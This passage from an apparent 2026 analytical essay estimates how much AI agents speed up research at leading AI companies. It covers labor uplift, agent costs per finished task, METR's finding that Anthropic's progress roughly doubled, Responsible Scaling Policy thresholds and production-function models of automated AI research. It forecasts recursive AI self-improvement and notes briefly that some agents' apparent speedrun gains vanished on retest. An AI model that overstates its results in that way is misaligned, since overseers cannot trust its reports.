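| Greenblatt, 1.7 in August | 1.9 | 2.2 |
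| Kwa, 2.5 in spring | 3.2 | 4.7 |

A labor uplift of 2 to 4 at the leading AI companies therefore seems defensible, and a little under 3 is a reasonable single guess. The highest figure in the table assumes the more optimistic starting point, the faster growth, and little wasted code. An uplift of 1.5 is still possible if much of the new code and many of the new experiments are of little use.

METR's study of Anthropic implies a labor uplift of about 3.7, which is near the top of this range. The study's estimate that the pace doubled is uncertain, since it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

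Cotra's estimate of 10 is much harder to reconcile with the code data. Even if code output has doubled since spring, to 16 times its old level, Kwa's simple formula gives a labor uplift of only 4 when coding is half the work. For an uplift of 10, AI would also have to make the other half about six times faster. It may do so for some kinds of analysis, but there is little sign that it does for meetings, planning or deciding what to study.

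An uplift of 2 to 4 would still support fairly early automation. If AI helped only with coding, and coding was half the work, a labor uplift of 2 would require a coding uplift of 4. If that coding uplift grew from December at Kokotajlo's rate until it reached his target, an Automated Coder would arrive around January 2028, about four months earlier than his August estimates imply. With a labor uplift of 2.8, it would arrive around July 2027. The true coding uplift is probably lower, because AI also helps with other work and some of the extra code has little value, so these dates are probably too early.

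### A trial that would narrow the range

A better trial would take place inside an AI company, where the relevant work happens. Researchers would list their plans for the next few weeks before learning which weeks they must work without AI. Managers would then rate the value of the results without knowing whether the researchers had used AI. The company would have to require participation or pay well for it, so that the people who rely most on agents don't drop out.

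The trial wouldn't need to be very large. If the value of a researcher's weekly output typically varies by a factor of two in either direction, 100 researcher-weeks with AI and 100 without would be enough to measure the uplift to within about 20%. A result of 2.5 would have a confidence interval of roughly 2.1 to 3.0. For a company with a thousand researchers, 100 researcher-weeks is about 0.2% of a year's work.

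However, taking AI away for a week could exaggerate its value. People who haven't written code by hand for months would be slow at first, and they would have to learn how the code that agents wrote works. The value of some research also takes much longer than a week to become clear, so managers would need to rate the results again later.

Another approach is to compare each generation of models with the one before, as METR's pilot did, and multiply the results. If three successive comparisons each found a speedup of 1.5, researchers would work about 3.4 times as fast with the newest model as with the oldest. METR's first trial suggests that the AI of early 2025 gave experienced developers little or no uplift, so a chain starting there would come close to measuring uplift over no AI. Each comparison would have to use the same broad mix of research tasks, because a chain of tests on making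 code faster would only measure how much better AI has become at that task.

Companies could also learn more from records they already keep. Amy Deng of METR has studied 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code to see whether such records can put an upper limit on productivity gains. An AI company has far more transcripts and knows which projects improved its models, so it could check whether those were the projects that agents sped up most.

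## What agents cost in money and computing power

Agents could make researchers much faster and still be too expensive to use for everything. At the leading AI companies, cost probably doesn't limit everyday coding and debugging much, since running an agent on a short job usually costs little compared with a researcher's pay. Cost matters more for open-ended work that needs many experiments, and for companies that have to buy agent time from others.

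### What OpenAI's researchers use

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day, up from $162 in July, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth, according to 凤凰网's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026), a Chinese news report. By November, the heaviest users were using up to $23,000 worth a day, Udinmwen reports.

The table compares these amounts with what a researcher costs. The lower wage, $150 an hour, is METR's estimate for people who do this kind of work. Researchers at leading AI companies probably cost more, so the last column assumes $500 an hour, or about $1 million a year.

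| Agent use per day | Relative to a researcher at $150 an hour | Relative to a researcher at $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $600 (median, August) | 0.5 times | 0.15 times |
| $7,000 (top tenth, August) | 5.8 times | 1.8 times |
| $23,000 (heaviest users, November) | 19 times | 5.8 times |

OpenAI calculated the August figures at list prices, the prices it charges outside developers for the same number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The $23,000 is presumably a list price too. As The Rundown AI notes, this doesn't show what OpenAI itself pays to run the agents.

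Epoch AI cites a gross margin of 40% for Anthropic in 2025, which means the company spent about 60 cents on computing power for every dollar of sales. If OpenAI's ratio were the same, $23,000 of agent use would cost it roughly $14,000 to provide.

Some customers also pay far less than list price. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison counted $2,180 worth of tokens in 30 days on two subscriptions that cost $200 in total. Business customers don't get this discount.

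The current growth in agent use can't last long. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the median researcher's use at $600 a day at list prices. If that doubled every month for a year, it would reach about $2.5 million a day.

### The price of an agent-hour

Anthropic used roughly $18,000 of computing power for 800 hours of agent work in its project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. That is about $22.50 an hour, much less than a researcher's wage.

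OpenAI's agents seem to cost more. In mid-August they ran for about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour workdays) per researcher per day. A tenth of the researchers used at least $7,000 worth a day and another 40% used at least $600 worth, so the average was at least $940, or $38 per agent hour at list prices. The true figure could easily be two or three times higher, because this estimate leaves out the less active half of researchers and includes only the minimum for everyone else.

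### Cost per finished task

A cheap agent that usually fails can cost more than a person. Let $a$ be the cost of one attempt, $k$ the cost of the time a person spends giving instructions and checking, and $p$ the success rate. If failures are obvious, for example because a program tests every answer, the person only has to check the attempt that works. The average cost per finished task is then

$$\frac{a}{p} + k$$

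If a person has to check every attempt, it is

$$\frac{a + k}{p}$$

Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, at a cost of $450, and an agent three hours per attempt, at $40 an hour, or $120. The researcher also spends half an hour, which costs $75, on each attempt that hasn't obviously failed. At OpenAI's October success rate of 46%, a finished task would cost $336 on average if all failures were obvious and $424 if none were. The agent would be cheaper than the researcher only if its success rate were above 32% in the first case and 43% in the second.

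So the agent is only slightly cheaper than the researcher when a person has to check every attempt. At the March success rate of 23%, it would have cost $848 per finished task, nearly twice as much as the researcher. The next table repeats the calculation, with the same checking, for other prices and for a better-paid researcher.

| Price of an agent-hour | Cost per finished task at 46% success, researcher at $150 an hour | Break-even success rate, researcher at $150 an hour | Break-even success rate, researcher at $500 an hour |
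|---|---|---|---|
| $22.50 | $310 | 32% | 21% |
| $40 | $424 | 43% | 25% |
| $80 | $685 | 70% | 33% |
| $150 | $1,141 | Never cheaper | 47% |

The formulas assume that an agent that fails a task will eventually succeed if it keeps trying. This is often wrong, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. But the break-even rates in the table stay the same if the researcher takes over after one failure. The average cost is then $a + k + (1-p)H$, where $H$ is the cost of the researcher doing the whole task. This is less than $H$ when $p$ is above $(a+k)/H$, the same break-even rate as for repeated attempts.

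The assumption that agents take as long as people matters more. If the agent finishes in one hour instead of three, the break-even rate at $40 an hour falls from 43% to 26%. Agents save even more time on some jobs. When Claude traced Anthropic's crashing training jobs to a debugging flag, two hours of agent time replaced two to three days of an engineer's work. The agent's time would cost $80 at $40 an hour, and the engineer's would cost $2,400 to $3,600 at $150 an hour. Not counting the time an engineer spends working with the agent, the agent could have failed 19 times out of 20 on such jobs and still been cheaper.

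### When more spending stops helping

Much of AI research has no clear end point, since a team can always try to make a training method a little more efficient. For this kind of work, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

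METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Answers from two prolific contributors implied that each further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, which METR estimates costs about $2,500. METR then had agents try to improve on a record from March 2026, which had a training time of about 86 seconds. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final code. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

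The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. For $3,000, a person would speed up training by about 1.2%, or one second. Even the best agents therefore ran out of good ideas quickly. METR compares them to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches, and who does well at first but doesn't pick twice as many apples in two days. Only about 70% of the best agents' contributions were good enough to merge.

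This is a small test, and the human costs are very uncertain. It also covers only agents working alone, which might achieve much more with a person suggesting what to try. Companies have released better models since July, so the horizons are probably longer now. The measure is still useful because it could show when there is no longer any budget at which people are more cost-effective than agents. METR points out that if this happened across AI research, the research would be considered automated under many definitions.

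Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR's agents had constant access to four servers of Nvidia H100 chips and probably ran more experiments than they needed. Still, if experiments are 80% of the cost, even free agents would make the work only 20% cheaper.

### What else the chips could do

Agents run on chips that a company could also use to run experiments, train its next model or serve customers. The opportunity cost of an hour of agent work is the value of whatever the company would otherwise have done with those chips.

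OpenAI has published figures that show how quickly chips can be reassigned. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the following week its allocation of chips to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This implies that the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

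The opportunity cost depends on what the agents displace. If OpenAI would otherwise have sold the computing power to a business at list price, $23,000 of agent use costs it about $23,000 in lost sales. If the computing power would have gone to subscribers like Willison, the loss could be nearer a tenth of that. Using chips that would have been idle overnight costs little more than the electricity. Companies also can't always move chips from customers to research. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI notes that developers may not control the chips on which cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft serve their models.

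Published figures on how companies divide their computing power don't show internal agents separately. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for serving customers or final training runs. The figures for Anthropic in 2025 combine experiments with training.

| Anthropic's spending in 2025 | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments and training | $4.1 billion | 42% |
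| Computing power for running models, mostly for customers | $2.7 billion | 28% |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion | 30% |

AI companies already spend much more on computing power than on staff. Epoch AI estimates that from August to December 2025, OpenAI spent $4 billion on running its models and $1 billion on staff. An AI company might therefore be willing to spend more on a researcher's agents than on the researcher, if the agents are worth it.

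Compute budgets have grown a lot since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, about as much as it spent on everything in 2025. Suppose a company with a compute budget of $40 billion a year has a thousand researchers, and each uses $2,000 of agent time per working day. That comes to $0.5 billion a year, or just over 1% of the budget. If each used $23,000 a day, the total would be $5.75 billion, or 14%, and the agents would start to take a noticeable amount of computing power away from experiments and customers.

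### Cheaper agents and longer jobs

Running agents is getting cheaper. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If prices fall in proportion, the cost of a given amount of agent work halves about every 15 months. It could fall faster, because cheaper models can increasingly do work that once required the best ones.

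But companies give agents longer jobs as the agents improve. OpenAI sampled individual users of its coding agent, Codex, and found that by May 2026 about a quarter had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. METR's time horizons are growing about tenfold a year. If the typical job also became ten times longer, and its cost rose in proportion, then after a year the three-hour job that now costs $120 would become a 30-hour job costing about $680.

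The agent's bill for the longer job would be nearly six times higher, but a researcher's time for the same job would cost $4,500, so one attempt by the agent would cost 15% as much as the researcher instead of 27%. Total spending can therefore rise quickly while agents become more economical. The main danger is that longer jobs fail more often, and a company may notice the failure only after paying for the whole run.

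Cost is already a concern for companies that buy their agents from others. Early in 2026, some encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible and even ranked employees by how many they used. By summer, as the cost of using the best models rose, 凤凰网 reports that more companies doubted whether the productivity gains justified the expense. It names Meta and Amazon among those that pulled back. A company that develops its own models has an advantage because it doesn't pay another company's profit margin.

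### Work that cost may limit in 2029

If agent work keeps getting 1.8 times cheaper each year, the $120 attempt will cost about $22 in three years. The break-even success rate for the three-hour task would then fall from 43% to 22%, and most of the remaining cost would be the researcher's own time. By 2029, price probably won't limit the use of agents for short, well-defined tasks, even at most companies that pay list price.

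Cost also seems unlikely to delay an Automated Coder by much. The reason for a long delay would more likely be that agents aren't good enough to replace human coders. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, the AI can use 5% of a company's computing power. With a compute budget of $40 billion a year, that is $2 billion, which buys 50 million agent-hours at $40 each. A thousand human coders work about 2 million hours a year, so the company could afford 25 agent-hours for every hour of human coding. At $150 per agent-hour, it could still afford almost seven.

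Cheaper agents save less on work that depends on experiments. If a research project costs $10,000 today, with $8,000 spent on experiments and $2,000 on agents, making agents 5.5 times cheaper by 2029 would save only about $1,600. The experiments might get cheaper too, but researchers often need to test ideas on larger models as the best models grow. If cheaper agents produce more ideas to test, more experiments will also compete for the same chips.

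## Whether AI progress has already sped up

If agents make researchers several times faster and companies can afford to use them widely, AI should be improving faster than it used to. The best evidence on this is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, which concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly good, but the claim that AI caused it depends largely on evidence that isn't public.

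### What METR saw

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Their combined time equaled that of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR statement that Mowshowitz quotes.

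The data included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. But METR learned when each one became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also needs companies to keep giving it access, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect this. These conflicts are real, but according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its finding probably doesn't just reflect its expectations.

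Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Midway through that work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

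The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

### About twice as fast, with a wide range

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

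The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
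| METR's overall judgment | About 2 |

The confidence interval is narrower than the true uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and not the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This illustrates Lewis's objection, since an index without natural units can't show whether the pace rose by a tenth or nearly tripled.

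Saturated benchmarks make this worse, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On a standard S-shaped curve, going from 98% to 99% on a test counts as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a few badly written questions can change a strong model's estimated ability a lot.

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, the pace presumably rose by less than the main analysis indicates.

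METR responds to these problems by saying that its judgment did not rest on benchmarks alone. It saw other signs of acceleration, but most of that evidence is redacted. A reader who trusts METR should probably stay close to its estimate of 2. The published analysis alone gives good reason to think that Anthropic sped up, but little reason to prefer an estimate of 1.9 to one of 1.4.

The estimate is also narrower than some news reports implied. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's finding is about tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR says the link between performance on these tasks and broader real-world ability is uncertain. A model could improve twice as fast on such tasks without improving any faster at choosing research directions.

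### The jump with Claude Mythos

A single unusually good model can make progress look as if it has sped up. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, the model was about 5.8 AECI points, or five months, ahead of the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only about one point above that trend. Anthropic said at the time that the gains it could identify came from human research rather than AI assistance, and that it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

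A jump like this could make progress appear to accelerate even if the underlying pace stayed the same. If that pace were 13.6 points a year, and Mythos added a one-time 5.8 points halfway through the year from October 2025, the total gain for that year would be 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the usual amount. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models would show a larger acceleration, about 1.6 times, because the jump falls in the middle of the period.

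So a single jump could account for most of the 1.7 that Anthropic had estimated before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz grants that, judging by the public models alone, progress may have jumped at Mythos and then continued at its old rate.

The newer, unreleased models are the best evidence that Mythos was not a one-time jump. If it had been, progress should have returned to its old rate afterward. Instead, adding these models raised the estimate to 1.9, and METR found that they made a lasting change more plausible than a jump. This seems right, although it rests on a few models from one company, all scored on increasingly saturated tests.

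### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

A lasting change could have causes other than AI doing research. For example, companies began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This sped up progress across the industry, and Anthropic may simply have benefited later than others.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this argument after METR's assessment, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong. The best public ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Nearly all of that speedup came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no such change. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the ordinary public index. Each company therefore sped up once. If AI agents had caused a second, separate acceleration,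 we might expect the industry's best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't.

This kind of gain would also run out. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on the rest of its training. Once the share reaches half, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

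METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in the late 2025 acceleration, and that AI became the main cause only later. That is plausible, since agents were much weaker in 2025. But if the pace doubled for one reason and stayed doubled for another, the original cause must have faded at about the rate that AI's contribution grew. Fading gains from reinforcement learning could produce this pattern, but it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a single constant cause, and METR's reasons for preferring its own account are redacted.

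Nostalgebraist's explanation therefore seems strong for the start of the acceleration but weaker for late 2026. By then, Anthropic's agents were writing most of its code and, by the company's estimate, leading about a quarter of its research. That work probably had some effect on the pace of progress.

### Larger training runs and more experiments

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs have been growing all along, but growth at a steady rate produces progress at a steady rate. The runs would have had to start growing more quickly to explain a doubled pace, and METR ruled this out after seeing the figures.

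That still leaves experiment compute, which a company can expand without enlarging its final training runs. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand it, because researchers who work faster with AI have more ideas to test, which makes each additional chip more valuable. A sensible company would increase its experiment compute roughly in proportion to the speedup. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

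The calculation uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labor, including the work of AI, and $C$ is experiment compute. If both grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the resulting speedup. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves AI with about 44%.

Whether this counts against METR's figure depends on the question being asked. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made them more useful, AI is in some sense responsible for what the chips produced. But a forecaster has to separate AI's contribution from that of the extra chips, because better agents could appear in a few months, while a company that wants more chips has to pay for them and wait for data centers. If chips caused half of the acceleration, the next doubling will need many more chips.

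Tadepalli's argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do and doesn't show how much its experiment compute grew. Hiring is another possible cause, and one Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor.

### How much of the acceleration AI explains

METR's figure of about 80% is a subjective guess that METR calls substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

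The interviews suggest that AI could have sped up progress by making experiments quicker to implement. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls in October, employees used emoji to vote on how much faster the best internal model made them, and the average was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

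METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" that it could soon. So far, then, AI has sped up development mainly by helping people.

The table shows how much AI alone would have sped up progress under different assumptions. It multiplies the speedup from AI by the speedup from other causes, so if AI explains half of a doubling, its factor is 1.41, because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2.

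| Total acceleration at Anthropic | AI's progress multiplier if it explains 50% | AI's progress multiplier if it explains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 1.9 | 1.38 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

The AI Futures Project used a multiplier of 1.7, which led it to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That multiplier fits a doubling of the pace of progress if AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, or a tripling if AI accounts for half. Greenblatt's earlier range of 1.15 to 1.3 fits a 1.4-fold acceleration. All of these figures are compatible with METR's published analysis. A multiplier of about 1.4 seems a reasonable middle estimate for someone who hasn't seen the redacted evidence, and 1.7 for someone who trusts METR's reading of it. The choice matters because a doubled pace implies that researchers' own work has become several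 times faster.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. One may still exist, since some bottlenecks appear only when a company reaches them. The supporting analysis is also redacted, so outsiders can't tell which possible bottlenecks METR examined. Still, the finding makes a sudden slowdown in early 2027 less likely, because a shortage severe enough to cause one would probably have been visible in Anthropic's own forecasts.

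### What Anthropic told the public

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

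METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It thought the public report would have been more informative if it had said "roughly two" instead of "less than two". The criticism is fair because "less than two", though consistent with the central estimate, could easily have led a reader to imagine a figure as low as 1.3.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

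The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
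- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Cotra could be right, but METR's estimate doesn't quite establish this, because the baselines differ. METR compares the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic averaged 14 points a year over the whole period but had earlier sustained 17, a current pace of 28 would be twice the average but only 1.65 times the fastest rate. The pace would have to reach 34, twice the fastest rate,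 to meet the threshold.

The condition about causes is much easier to meet, because AI only has to be a plausible explanation. Even Tadepalli's lower share might be enough. The policy also covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so the company could meet the threshold before its models' scores show a doubling. METR sees no obvious bottleneck ahead, so "imminently" seems about right.

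Anthropic's view changed quickly. In April, it estimated that staff would need about ten times the uplift it had observed to double the overall pace of progress, but by August its private central estimate of the speedup was almost 2x. Uplift probably did not rise tenfold in four months, so it is more likely that the April estimate was far too pessimistic about how much research benefits from faster researchers, or that causes other than AI account for much of the change.

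### The public frontier

If AI were speeding up research everywhere, the best public models should be improving faster too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April with four measures of capability: Epoch's own ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, and repeated this as it added more data. This is a better test than checking which curve fits best overall, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

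Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data can't rule out that progress is still speeding up.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. It suggests that progress may have stayed steady because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and because companies have not focused their training on this kind of task.

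These results support nostalgebraist's explanation of the first acceleration more than METR's, because the acceleration began in 2024, when agents could do little research. They also suggest that it was largest on the mathematics and programming tasks that companies train for. But Epoch AI published the results in April, so they can't show whether agents have caused a second acceleration since then.

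Growth in an industry-wide total can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a fairly steady three to four times a year, and Anthropic's at ten. The total grew faster because Anthropic became a larger part of it. The same can happen with capability scores when one company overtakes another, so it is better to measure each company separately.

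OpenAI has started to publish a comparable measure. Its November 18 report on research acceleration includes an "OpenAI ECI", which measures results and supplements its counts of code and experiments. In September, OpenAI said only that its counts fit a broad impression among staff that agents were meaningfully accelerating research.

OpenAI is also a useful comparison for Anthropic. Reasoning models already sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024, so a further acceleration there in 2026 could not be a delayed effect of adopting them. If OpenAI's agents are about as widely used as Anthropic's but OpenAI's index keeps rising at the 2025 pace, that would be good evidence that something other than agents sped up Anthropic's progress.

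### Data that would settle AI's contribution

The most valuable missing figure is probably the ratio of Anthropic's experiment compute to what its earlier trend would have provided. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, a ratio of four speeds up software progress 1.87 times without any help from AI. If experiment compute stayed on trend, it explains none of the acceleration. Anthropic could publish this ratio without revealing its research methods, although competitors might learn something about its budget.

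Companies could also measure progress without a benchmark index. Each quarter, a company could record how much computing power it needs to train a model that predicts text it hasn't seen to a fixed accuracy. If that amount used to halve every eight months and now halves every four, the algorithms for pretraining are improving twice as fast. This measure would not capture gains from reinforcement learning, which would need a similar test with fixed tasks the company had never used in training.

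To separate the effect of better AI agents from the effect of more chips, a company could give two similar teams the same compute for experiments, but give one team the latest agents and the other agents from a year earlier. After a few months, the company would test each team's improvements in a larger training run. The difference in results would show how much a year of progress in agents adds when compute stays the same. A single lucky idea could decide one comparison, so the company would need to repeat it with many teams.

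Later data will also help show what caused the acceleration. If reinforcement learning caused most of it, the pace should fall back during 2027 even as agents keep improving. If agents are now the main cause, progress should stay at least twice as fast as before and probably speed up further. At the old pace, the AECI score of Anthropic's best model would rise about 7 points in six months, and at double that pace it would rise about 14.

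## How faster research work turns into faster AI progress

Even if agents made researchers ten times faster at everything, AI progress would probably be only about 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast, because it also depends on larger training runs and on chips for experiments. Better AI then speeds up research further, but the remaining ideas also get harder to find. Forecasts for 2029 depend heavily on which effect is stronger.

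### From better algorithms to overall progress

Faster researchers mainly speed up the part of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms. Suppose algorithms supply a share $a$ of the growth and start improving $G$ times as fast, while training compute grows as before. The progress multiplier is then

$$M = (1-a) + aG$$

Doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast if they supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two thirds.

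The share of AI progress that comes from better algorithms is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. The estimates it collects for algorithmic efficiency range from threefold a year for pretraining to tenfold for the whole training process. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore supply about 40% to 60% of the growth. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the pace of progress would require algorithms to improve about 2.7 to 3.4 times as fast as they do now.

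### Researchers need experiments

The next step is to combine research labor with experiment compute. Economists use a production function for this:

$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here $R$ is research effort, $L$ is labor (including the work of AI), and $C$ is experiment compute. All three equal 1 without AI. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $R = \sqrt{LC}$, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. Ten times as much labor then gives $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as much research effort.

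The table assumes that experiment compute stays fixed and that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort. The last column uses one half and two thirds as the share of AI progress that comes from algorithms.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labor | Research effort with unlimited labor | Progress multiplier with 10 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
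| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 | 1.9 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit | 2.8 to 3.4 |

The elasticity of 0.83 comes from an earlier post by Tom Davidson, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Under that assumption, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30.

The formula also gives labor and compute equal weight, which may overstate labor's contribution. If a company spends sensibly, the weight of each input should match its share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also gives compute a weight of about two thirds. With a weight of one third for labor and an elasticity of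 1, ten times the labor gives only 2.2 times the research effort.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra did this calculation in reverse after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. A doubled pace requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, doubling research effort takes four times the labor, so Cotra squared both ends of the range and got a labor uplift of 4 to 9.

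The result depends a lot on the assumptions. The next table assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of progress and that experiment compute stays on its old trend.

| AI's progress multiplier | Speedup of algorithms needed | Labor uplift needed, equal weights | Labor uplift needed if labor's weight is one third | Labor uplift needed if the elasticity is 0.5 |
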